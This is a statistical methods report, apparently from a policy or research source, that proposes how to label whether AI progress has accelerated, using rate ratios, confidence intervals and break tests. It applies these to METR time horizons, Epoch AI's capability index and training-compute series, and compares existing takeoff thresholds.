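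The decline in Anthropic's loss sped up on all three scales tried here, so that finding, unlike the size of the speed-up, does not depend on which of them is used for the labels. The loss, which is measured on different data and in different units from OpenAI's, was 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model that November. It fell 2.7 times as fast per year in the second period as in the first. The ratio is 3.0 if we take logarithms of the loss, and 4.8 if we take logarithms of the loss above an assumed floor of 0.20. Any quoted ratio should therefore be given with its scale.

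### Two separate judgements

The scheme below is a proposal, not an established standard. It separates two judgements about pace that scenario labels usually combine. The first is the shape of the curve over a stated period (linear, subexponential, exponential or superexponential). The second is whether the recent rate has slowed, continued or accelerated relative to a stated baseline period.

Both linear and exponential trends can speed up or slow down. Sales of AI computing power grow exponentially but have slowed, while ECI rises linearly but has accelerated. Labeling these trends only "exponential" or "linear" would leave out those changes.

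The change is easier to define. It depends on the rate ratio, the recent growth rate divided by the baseline rate:

- Slowed: below 0.67.
- Continued: 0.67 to 1.5.
- Accelerated: above 1.5.

For a quantity on a ratio scale, the later rate and the baseline rate are both logarithmic, so their ratio does not depend on the unit. For an index, both are in points per year, so their ratio does not depend on the unit or on where the index sets its zero. If the baseline rate is close to zero, the ratio is not useful, because almost any growth would count as an acceleration. In that case, both rates have to be reported without a label.

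A label applies only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the rate ratio (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) lies inside one band. Otherwise the result is "undetermined". A series with an interval of 1.6 to 2.2 is "accelerated", but one with an interval of 1.1 to 2.6 is "undetermined", even though the middle of that range is well above the cut-off. This differs from an ordinary significance test, which checks only whether the rate has changed. An interval of 0.7 to 0.9 is clear evidence of slower growth, but the label is still "continued" because the change is too small. A series is labelled "continued" only when the data rule out large changes in both directions, so failing to detect a change is not enough.

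Shape can use the same two numbers. Let G be the factor by which the quantity grows over the period, q the growth rate at the end divided by the growth rate at the start, and s the yearly gain at the end divided by the yearly gain at the start. Since the yearly gain is the size times the growth rate,

s = G × q

Exponential growth therefore gives q = 1 and s = G, and linear growth gives s = 1 and q = 1/G. Real data never fit either exactly, so each shape has a band of values. The last column shows the test results after five years for four of the invented curves from the first table of growth shapes.

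| Shape | Growth rate, end ÷ start (q) | Yearly gain, end ÷ start (s) | Invented curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | q = 0.29, s = 1.0 |
| Subexponential | Below 0.67 | Above 1.5 | q = 0.44, s = 2.3 |
| Exponential | 0.67 to 1.5 | Above 1.5 | q = 1.0, s = 12 |
| Superexponential | Above 1.5 | Above 1.5 | q = 2.7, s = 135 |

The fifth curve, which is logistic, has q = 0.47 and s = 2.7, so it counts as subexponential. This label is fair because each doubling takes longer than the last. If the yearly gain also shrinks, with s below 0.67, the series is still subexponential, but the label should come with a note that growth may be levelling off.

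The test needs a period in which the quantity grows substantially. If it has grown by only 20%, exponential growth would give s = 1.2 and linear growth q = 0.83. Both numbers are inside the middle band, so the shape would be undetermined. The period must also be long enough. After two years the superexponential curve has q = 1.3 and the logistic one 0.85, so the test would class both as exponential. Only s is defined for an index without a true zero, such as ECI, so ECI can be labelled linear or bending upwards or downwards, but not exponential.

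Anyone applying the scheme has to fix the baseline period and the list of models before calculating anything. In Anthropic's loss figures, starting the baseline with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowers the rate ratio from 2.7 to 1.7. Leaving out the internal models and ending with Opus 5.5, released in September with a loss of 0.243, lowers the ratio to 1.1 with the earlier start and 0.7 with the later one. These two-point estimates are rough at best, but an analyst who chose the start and the models after seeing the results could report either an acceleration or none from the same chart.

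### Why 0.67 and 1.5?

The two cut-offs are reciprocals, so that a change labelled an acceleration would be labelled a slowdown if the two periods were swapped. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from 1 but would not guarantee this. A rate ratio of 1.6 would be an acceleration, but its reciprocal, 0.63, would not be a slowdown.

Rate ratios of 1.5 and 0.67 also represent changes large enough to upset a plan. At 1.5, three years of progress at the old rate take two years, and at 0.67, two years of progress take three. If a department expects AI to acquire some ability in six years, the ability would arrive in four years at the higher ratio and nine at the lower. Many budgets and training programmes could not absorb an error of that size, while a ratio of 1.1 would bring the date forward by only about half a year.

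Narrower bands would be hard to use with real data. A series counts as "continued" only if its interval fits between the cut-offs. Even if the true rate ratio were exactly 1, this would require a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) below about 21% with cut-offs of 0.67 and 1.5, and below 11% with cut-offs of 0.8 and 1.25. Cut-offs of 0.5 and 2 would allow a standard error of 35%, but progress could then be almost twice as fast as before and still count as "continued".

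The next table shows how moving the cut-offs affects the labels for some ratios from the earlier sections. It treats the ratios as exact, although they are not.

| Series | Rate ratio | 0.8 and 1.25 | 0.67 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, from April 2024 | 1.9 | Accelerated | Accelerated | Continued |
| METR's time horizon, from October 2024 | 1.4 | Accelerated | Continued | Continued |
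| AI computing power sold, from 2024 | 0.51 | Slowed | Slowed | Continued |

The narrow bands label all three as changed, and the wide ones label none. The middle pair gives ECI and the time horizon different labels. Epoch AI considers the two accelerations consistent with each other, and they may well be two noisy measurements of the same event, so the different labels don't show that one kind of ability sped up and the other did not.

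The cut-offs also determine how long a label takes to appear. On the OECD's accelerating path, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the current growth rate passes 1.25 times its starting value after 14 months, 1.5 times after 23 months and 2 times after 35 months. Even with perfect data, it would take nearly two years to identify that scenario under the proposed scheme. A government that needs earlier warning should use a lower cut-off and accept more false alarms.

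### Thresholds already in use

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The definition specifies the quantity to measure and the length of both intervals. It needs no baseline period because it compares two intervals in the same series, with growth of about 19% a year in the four-year interval and 100% in the one-year interval.

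"Slow" describes how gradually the change arrives. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so even the four-year doubling has a rate ratio of nearly 6 relative to today. A slow takeoff that goes on to a one-year doubling would count as both accelerated and superexponential. A practical drawback of the definition is that nobody can tell which kind of takeoff is under way until one of the two doublings has happened.

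Economists who study whether AI could transform growth often use a fixed growth rate as their threshold. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year in gross world product, the output of all countries together. That is a doubling every 2.6 years and a rate ratio of about 9 relative to 3% growth. The threshold doesn't depend on earlier growth, which makes it easy to check. But the rate alone doesn't specify how long the growth must last. After a catastrophe that destroyed a quarter of world output, one year of 33% growth would meet the threshold while only restoring what was lost. Explosive growth can also be "slow" in Christiano's sense, because at a steady 30%, output nearly triples in four years without doubling in any one year.

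*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes pace with a research-speed multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. This compares the company's progress with what the same researchers would achieve at the same time without AI tools. No published series measures that hypothetical progress, so it has to be estimated from surveys, experiments or models. A rate ratio compares two actual periods, but it can't show what caused the difference between them.

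The multiplier also covers only algorithms, whereas models improve through added compute too. Compute grows at 0.70 OOMs a year and efficiency at 0.78, so effective compute grows at 1.48. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow at 0.70 + 1.56 = 2.26 OOMs a year, a rate ratio of 1.5. A multiplier of 1.5 would give a rate ratio of 1.3. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress therefore only just reaches the proposed cut-off for "accelerated", and a multiplier of 1.5 would count as "continued" even though it would be a startling change inside a company.

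Anthropic's threshold is the closest to a rate ratio. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring in place by then. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defined "dramatic acceleration" more exactly. It specified a quantity (the effective compute of the world's most capable model), a duration (one year) and a baseline (the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024). Anthropic put that pace at roughly 35× a year, so two years of progress in one would be about 1,000×.

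Each part of that wording affects the answer. METR's investigation of Anthropic, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, used test scores instead of effective compute and a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration of ECI to April 2024. A baseline that starts around then is probably faster than one that ends before it, and so harder to double. A claim of "two years of progress in one" can therefore be true against a 2018–2024 baseline but false against a 2024–2025 one. The threshold in Rodriguez's description also refers to a speed-up that comes from AI, and test scores would look the same if the company had hired better researchers instead.

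A threshold of exactly 2 is also hard to apply, because no measurement of AI progress is good enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Rodriguez recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, while METR got 1.97 from the company's private data. METR's published estimate is 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so under the interval rule it would be undetermined whether progress had passed a threshold of 2. (With the proposed cut-off of 1.5, the result depends on how METR rounded the lower end.) Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. The interval rule is for describing what the data have established, but it seems right for a company deciding on precautions to act before the whole interval is above the threshold,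 because acting late could do far more harm than acting early.

| Threshold | Quantity | Compared with | Duration | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | World output | An earlier or later stretch of the same series | Four years, then one | 19% a year before 100% |
| Explosive growth | World output | Nothing | Open | 30% a year |
| Research-speed multiplier | Algorithmic progress | The same work without AI | Open | Any multiple |
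| Dramatic acceleration (2025 wording) | Effective compute of the most capable model | Average pace, 2018–2024 | One year | 2 times the baseline |
| "Accelerated" as proposed here | Any series with a suitable scale | A stated baseline period | A stated recent period | More than 1.5 times the baseline |

### Are the cut-offs arbitrary?

The rate-ratio threshold of 1.5 is partly arbitrary. AI doesn't change in any special way when the ratio reaches 1.5, and the arguments above would support 1.4 or 1.6 almost as well. They do rule out 1.05, because no current data series could establish a speed-up that small, and 5, because a fourfold speed-up would then be labelled "continued".

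A writer who uses "accelerated" without a number still has a cut-off, but readers can't see it, and the writer can move it when the data come in. Publishing the number in advance prevents both problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) asks planners for concrete triggers tied to observable indicators, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. That threshold is no less arbitrary than a cut-off of 1.5, but planners can still agree beforehand to revisit their assumptions when AI reaches it.

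A better objection is that labels discard information, since ratios of 1.49 and 1.51 get different labels while 1.6 and 6 get the same one. Reports should therefore always give the rate ratio, its interval and the baseline alongside the label. A reader who thinks only a doubling deserves the label can then apply a cut-off of 2 without redoing the analysis. A health service with a ten-year building programme may reasonably choose different cut-offs from a security agency that has to react within months, provided each chooses before it sees the result.

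## Estimating a growth rate and testing whether it has changed

The proposed labels depend on a rate ratio and its 95% interval. Anyone with a list of dated measurements can work these out in six steps:

1. Choose which models count, and when each period begins and ends, before looking at the results.
2. Take the base-10 logarithm of each value, so that the slope comes out in OOMs a year. For an index such as ECI, keep the points as they are.
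3. Fit a straight line to the values against the release dates.
4. Report the slope with its 95% interval.
5. Fit separate lines to the baseline and recent periods, and calculate the rate ratio.
6. Compare the straight line with other curves.

The later steps need more data than the earlier ones because the ratio of two slopes is more uncertain than a single slope, and a difference in shape is usually even harder to detect.

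### The error in a growth rate

The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. The standard error of its slope is

SE = σ / (s × √n)

Here σ is the scatter (the typical distance of a point from the line), s is the standard deviation of the release dates in years, and n is the number of models. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the slope.

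Suppose developers release 12 models evenly over T years and the true growth rate is 5× a year. The scatter is 0.3 OOM, so a typical model is a factor of two above or below the trend. Evenly spread dates have a standard deviation of about T/√12. With n = 12, the √n in the standard error formula cancels this √12, so the standard error is 0.3/T OOM per year.

Two years of data give a standard error of 0.15 OOMs a year. The 95% range is 0.70 ± 0.29, which is roughly 2.5× to 10× a year. One year of data doubles the error, and the range becomes 1.3× to 19×. At one end of that range the quantity doubles every 2.8 months, and at the other every 2.7 years. (Even these ranges are a little too narrow. With only 12 points the multiplier should be 2.23 instead of 1.96, which makes the two-year range 2.3× to 11×.)

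Collecting data over a longer period reduces the standard error of the growth rate more than adding models from the same period. Doubling the period from two years to four, at the same pace of releases, would cut the standard error by a factor of 2.8, because the release dates would be more spread out and there would be twice as many models. Using four times as many models from the original two years would only halve it.

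### Comparing two periods

If two periods have no models in common, the standard error of the difference between their slopes is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If developers release six models a year, with the same scatter as before, each slope has a standard error of 0.42/T^1.5, where T is the length of each period in years. The standard error of the difference is then 0.60/T^1.5.

A rate ratio of 1.5 means that growth rises from 0.70 to 1.05 OOMs a year, a gap of 0.35. The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

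T = (1.96 × 0.60 / 0.35)^(2/3) = 2.2 years

With periods of that length, an analyst would still miss the change half the time, because the estimated gap is equally likely to fall below or above the true one. An 80% chance of detecting the change requires replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which lengthens each period to 2.8 years. Distinguishing a rate ratio of 1.5 from 1 then takes a total of nearly six years of data. Even if the baseline rate were known exactly, the recent period would have to last 2.3 years. Halving the scatter to 0.15 OOM would shorten each period to 1.8 years.

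The rate ratio needs its own confidence interval, which contains every value k for which the recent slope minus k times the baseline slope is within 1.96 × √(SE₂² + k² × SE₁²) of zero. The table applies this rule to periods of different lengths, with six models a year.

| Length of each period | Models in each | 95% range for a rate of 5× a year | 95% range for a rate ratio estimated at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
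| 1 year | 6 | 0.7× to 34× | 0.3 upwards, no upper limit |
| 2 years | 12 | 2.5× to 10× | 0.93 to 2.7 |
| 3 years | 18 | 3.5× to 7.2× | 1.15 to 2.0 |
| 4 years | 24 | 3.9× to 6.4× | 1.26 to 1.8 |

The "accelerated" label requires the whole interval to be above 1.5. If the true growth rate doubled, an analyst would need about 3.3 years of data on each side of the change to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement.

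### How choices move the answer

The simplest estimate uses only the first and last measurements. The three-month doubling time given earlier was calculated this way, from the Government Office for Science's figures of 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, attributes the 4 minutes to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Starting from that date, the same increase took 35 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.7 months.

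The Office's starting date looks like a mistake, so the three-month trend is probably too fast. The two rates differ by a factor of 1.5, so a wrong starting year is enough to bring a steady trend to the cut-off for "accelerated". The estimate also depends on the last measurement. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon, runs from 5 to 66 hours. With the correct starting date, the doubling time is 5.6 months at the lower limit and 3.5 months at the upper limit.

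A fitted line uses more of the data, but the result still depends on which models count. Epoch AI lists METR's earlier estimates of time horizons for models released up to November 2025. Least-squares lines through four selections from that list, all starting in March 2023, give these results:

| Models included | Number | Scatter (OOM) | Growth per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that set a record on release | 13 | 0.11 | 4.3× | 3.5× to 5.3× |
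| All | 30 | 0.29 | 5.0× | 3.4× to 7.3× |
| All, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 31 | 0.32 | 5.8× | 3.9× to 8.7× |
| Those with "GPT" in their name | 8 | 0.31 | 3.7× | 1.9× to 7.4× |

Adding GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct raises the estimate from 5.0× to 5.8×, because a weak model near the start of the series pulls that end of the line down and makes the slope steeper. Whether the model belongs in the series depends on its date. Epoch AI's list gives September 2023, but the METR data used in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) give March 2022, which is before the series starts.

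The last row uses the selection rule from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which projects capabilities to 2030 from 10 of the 32 models on METR's list, those with "gpt" in their names. This rule leaves out OpenAI's o1 and o3 but includes gpt-oss-120b, which came out two days before GPT-5 and had less than a third of its time horizon. Selecting by name is easy to reproduce, but the resulting trend depends on how OpenAI names its models as well as on its progress.

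Lines fitted to record-setting models look much more precise than they are. Keeping only the records removes the weaker releases between them, which reduces the scatter from 0.29 to 0.11 OOM. A model with a lucky high score also keeps later models of equal ability off the list. Repeating each record for every day until the next one would turn the 13 records into nearly 1,000 daily values, and the error calculated with the standard-error formula would shrink about ninefold without any new information.

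More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To avoid this, Epoch AI tries drawing a straight line between successive records instead of holding each one flat until the next. Its broad conclusions hold for this version of the data and for three others, which use records at release, the main numbered releases and the best score each day.

Models from one laboratory are not independent observations. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, and 10 of them came from OpenAI, including both o3 and o3-pro, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The 12 models in the earlier example would carry about as much information as six independent models if they came from four families of three, with each family's models released close together and their deviations from the trend correlated at 0.5. The two-year range would then widen from 2.5×–10× to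 1.9×–13×.

Some data points are also far less certain than others, and the newest are often the least certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the last model in the record series above, runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. Moving this point from the bottom to the top of its interval raises the growth rate from 3.9× to 5.1× a year. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Analysts can give uncertain points less weight, usually by weighting each point in proportion to 1/SE². But weighting doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, which affects many points at once because METR tests every model on the same tasks.

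Finally, revisions to old values can change the estimated growth rate. METR originally put GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's at 137 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 6.2 months. The later figures quoted by Lee, 4 minutes and 3 hours, imply about 5.2 months. Revisions can also lower the estimated growth rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut is 0.10 OOM, so if it affected only the end of a two-year series, it would lower the growth rate calculated from the first and last values by about 0.05 OOMs a year.

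Revisions can even change which model holds a record. In December 2025, Epoch AI scored Gemini 3 Pro two ECI points above GPT-5.2, but in its September 2026 data GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. Anyone comparing a new analysis with an old one should therefore refit both periods on the same version of the series.

### Testing for a break

A break test checks whether two lines fit a series much better than one. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard version in 1960. The analyst names a date in advance, fits one line to the whole series and then a separate line to each side, and calculates

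F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and RSS₂ is the sum around the two lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement counts as evidence of a change only if F exceeds a critical value. With 24 models, that value is about 3.5 at the usual 5% significance level.

Chow's test is valid only if the analyst chooses the date without using the data. An analyst who tries 20 dates and reports the best has 20 chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 64% instead of 5%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the true risk is lower, but still well above 5%. Running Chow's test at a bend seen in a chart has the same problem, because the analyst has already searched the data by eye.

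Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method in the 1990s for detecting breaks at unknown dates. A computer tries every way of dividing the series into segments of some minimum length and keeps the division with the smallest sum of squared errors. The test then compares the improvement in fit with critical values that account for the search. In the standard case of a long series without a time trend, where one coefficient may change, the search raises the critical value from 3.8 to nearly 9. The method can also test for further breaks.

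Epoch AI used this kind of search to find that ECI sped up in April 2024. It took the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025, tried 5,000 break dates, and for each date fitted two lines that met there. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

Epoch AI then compared one line with two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC. Apart from a constant, these are

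AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower value is better, so both criteria reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. AIC fell from 48.8 for one line to 43.6 for two, and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI translates these into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break.

The evidence ratio of 13.5 is too high, because ordinary AIC penalizes extra parameters too little when there are so few points. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters, including the scatter. With 17 points, this reduces the AIC advantage of two lines over one from 5.2 to 1.6, and the evidence ratio to about 2.2. Epoch AI counts the break date as one parameter, which may still be too small a penalty for a date chosen after 5,000 attempts.

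The conclusion also depends on the prior odds. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests starting from odds such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line and updating them. A Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a break would shift those odds to only 1.4 to 1 in favour of a break.

Epoch AI's more useful result is probably its 90% intervals, which come from refitting the model to random resamples of the data. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3× to 3.1×, and the interval for the date of the break is March 2023 to August 2024, a range of nearly a year and a half. The speed-up interval is entirely above 1, but part of it is below the proposed cut-off of 1.5.

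METR's series gives similar results. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removes a random 20% of the record-setting models thousands of times and finds the best-fitting break each time. Half the breaks fall between late February and early May 2024, but the 5th percentile is the start of 2023. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here* also finds breaks in March and April 2024, for horizons at 50% and 80% success. These analyses use largely the same measurements, so their agreement mostly shows that the method is repeatable.

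Both break dates come before the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but those models may still have caused the change in trend. Epoch AI later found that they brought a one-off jump in capability as well as a steeper trend. A fit whose two lines must meet at the break cannot include a jump, so it may place the break earlier to compensate.

The agreement between ECI and METR's time horizon isn't conclusive either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that both may show the same measurement artefact. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identified one possible source of such an artefact in METR's series. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3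 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through most of that 2-to-30-minute range between March 2023 and late 2024, so steady gains in ability could have made the horizon grow faster during that period. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend.

### Exponential, logistic or superexponential?

A logistic curve with ceiling K grows at the rate r(1 − y/K). On a logarithmic chart, it falls below the matching exponential by −log₁₀(1 − y/K) OOMs:

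| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Gap below the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.004 OOM |
| 10% | 90% | 0.05 OOM |
| 33% | 67% | 0.18 OOM |
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 OOM |

If individual models typically scatter 0.3 orders of magnitude around the trend, a logistic curve doesn't fall that far below its early exponential trend until it reaches half its ceiling. Before then, almost any high ceiling fits the data, and so does an exponential with no ceiling.

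Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They put the inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink, at 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

Most of that difference probably comes from the scale used to measure errors. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 20% error on a horizon of 160 minutes adds about 1,000 to the sum of squares, while predicting 2.5 minutes for a model whose horizon is half a minute adds 4. The logistic fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because the curves minimise different errors, their own curves have more parameters, and the test uses the same data as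 the fit.

New data soon contradicted the simple logistic curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading horizons were 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July, so the ceiling must have been a little over three hours. Even the lower bound of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 5 hours.

Ge and colleagues also propose that capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The base curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The combined model's projections nearly match METR's exponential until July 2026 and then level off. The model mainly illustrates that a series of separate S-curves can resemble one exponential as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. Ge and colleagues present it as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential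 growth could continue.

Other analyses compare the exponential with faster curves. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* models every task's difficulty and every AI's ability together, and tries four shapes for ability over time. Because ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, a straight line in ability is an exponential in hours. The four shapes predict held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years:

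| Ability over time | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
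| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That interval assumes exponential growth, so it leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the trend. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the prior estimate of that date. METR (2026) sees a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow superexponentially, because a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, but METR has little data on how the growth rate would change.

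In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested its eight curves on later data instead of relying on a penalty for extra parameters. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated. For ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

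On a fourth measure, built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, a single line did best. That series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break. On each of the other three measures, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot give a precise growth rate. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

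### How soon would an acceleration show?

The calculations above suggest that a change in pace takes years to confirm, but simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* give a much shorter time. Ho and colleagues simulated AI models whose capability improves steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast. Each model gets scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The procedure estimates capability from these scores, fits two lines to the estimates for frontier models, with the break where the fit is best, and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes exceeds a threshold. With moderate noise, it detects a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

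Noise has the largest effect on how long it takes to detect an acceleration. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level makes detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection is 27% faster when all models accelerate than when only a quarter do, while the size of the acceleration makes surprisingly little difference.

The simulated data are far more informative than the real frontier data. The example settings produce 600 models in ten years, or 15 every three months, while real reasoning models set only 13 ECI records in 21 months. The simulated noise is about a tenth of a year's progress, compared with nearly half a year's in the 12-model example. With 15 models in three months and so little noise, the standard-error formula gives an error of about 0.18 capability units a year, so a doubling from 0.55 to 1.10 units a year would be clearly visible.

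The procedure also requires little evidence, because it reports an acceleration whenever the estimated ratio passes the threshold, however wide the uncertainty interval. When Ho and colleagues simulated series without any acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and length of the series. If an acceleration had a 20% chance of happening and the procedure never missed one, a 38% false-alarm rate would mean that only about 40% of the accelerations it reported were real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

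On real data, the procedure finds a break in April 2024. The rate of progress rises from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the authors' threshold of 2. When they add the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and the break moves to mid-2024. The authors also warn in their summary of the paper that a real acceleration may be gradual. A method that looks for a single date would then describe it poorly, and early detection would be even harder because the growth rate just after the supposed break would be close to the old one.

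## Labelling the compute series

Operations, dollars and watts have a true zero, so any of the proposed labels can apply to the compute series. Epoch AI publishes nearly all of these series, often without an interval for the rate. The table uses the cut-offs of 0.67 and 1.5 to label each one.

| Series | What counts | Span and points | Growth per year | Shape | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
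| Training compute, frontier language models | Five largest at release | 2020 to July 2025, 42 models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Exponential or slightly steeper | Undetermined to mid-2025, no label for 2026 |
| Training compute, notable models | Influential, record-setting or widely used models | 2010 to September 2025, 428 models | 4.7× (90% interval 4.3× to 5.2×) | Exponential | Undetermined |
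| Computing power of AI chips sold | Main chips of five designers | 2023 to mid-2026, about 14 quarters | 2.5× since 2024, no interval | Exponential since 2024 | Slowed relative to 2023 |
| Chip performance per dollar | Spending on AI chips | 2023 to 2026, quarterly | 1.49×, no interval | Undetermined | Depends on the window |
| Cost of training | Leading training runs | Not given | 3.5×, no interval | No label | No label |
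| Rated power of chips sold | Nvidia and Google chips | Late 2022 to autumn 2024, 8 quarters | 3.8×, then 2.6× | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Largest AI data centre | Record holder at each date | Since August 2024, a handful of records | 3.3×, no interval | Undetermined | No baseline |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies | Company totals | March 2023 to early 2026, two points | About 1.6× | No label | No label |

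### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* defines the frontier series as models that handle language and were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of these models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's published list of training compute leaves 42 models, from Google's Meena in January 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. A least-squares line through them rises 4.8× a year (95% interval 4.1× to 5.6×), with a scatter of 0.33 OOM.

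Half of the 42 models came out before 2023 and half after. Compute grew 4.5× a year across the first 21 and 5.6× a year across the last 21. The rate ratio is 1.13, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 1.71. That rules out a slowdown up to mid-2025, but the interval covers both "continued" and "accelerated", so the change is undetermined. In a Chow test, F is 0.18, below the value of about 3.2 needed to favor two lines over one.

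The compute used for the largest training run grew a little more slowly, at 4.2× a year, from 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3 in May 2020 to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

The series for notable models is much broader. A model qualifies if its paper is highly cited, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it is historically important, or many people use it. The 428 models include both Grok 4 and FGN, a weather model that Google DeepMind released a month earlier with a fifty-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI's headline growth rate for this group is 4.4× a year, while its regression table gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×.

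Dividing the frontier rate by the notable rate gives 1.04, or 1.09 with the headline figure. The 95% interval for the first ratio would be roughly 0.87 to 1.21 if the two estimates were independent, but they aren't fully independent because the frontier models are on both lists. The ratio shows that compute grew at about the same pace in both groups. It can't show an acceleration because it compares two groups of models, not two periods.

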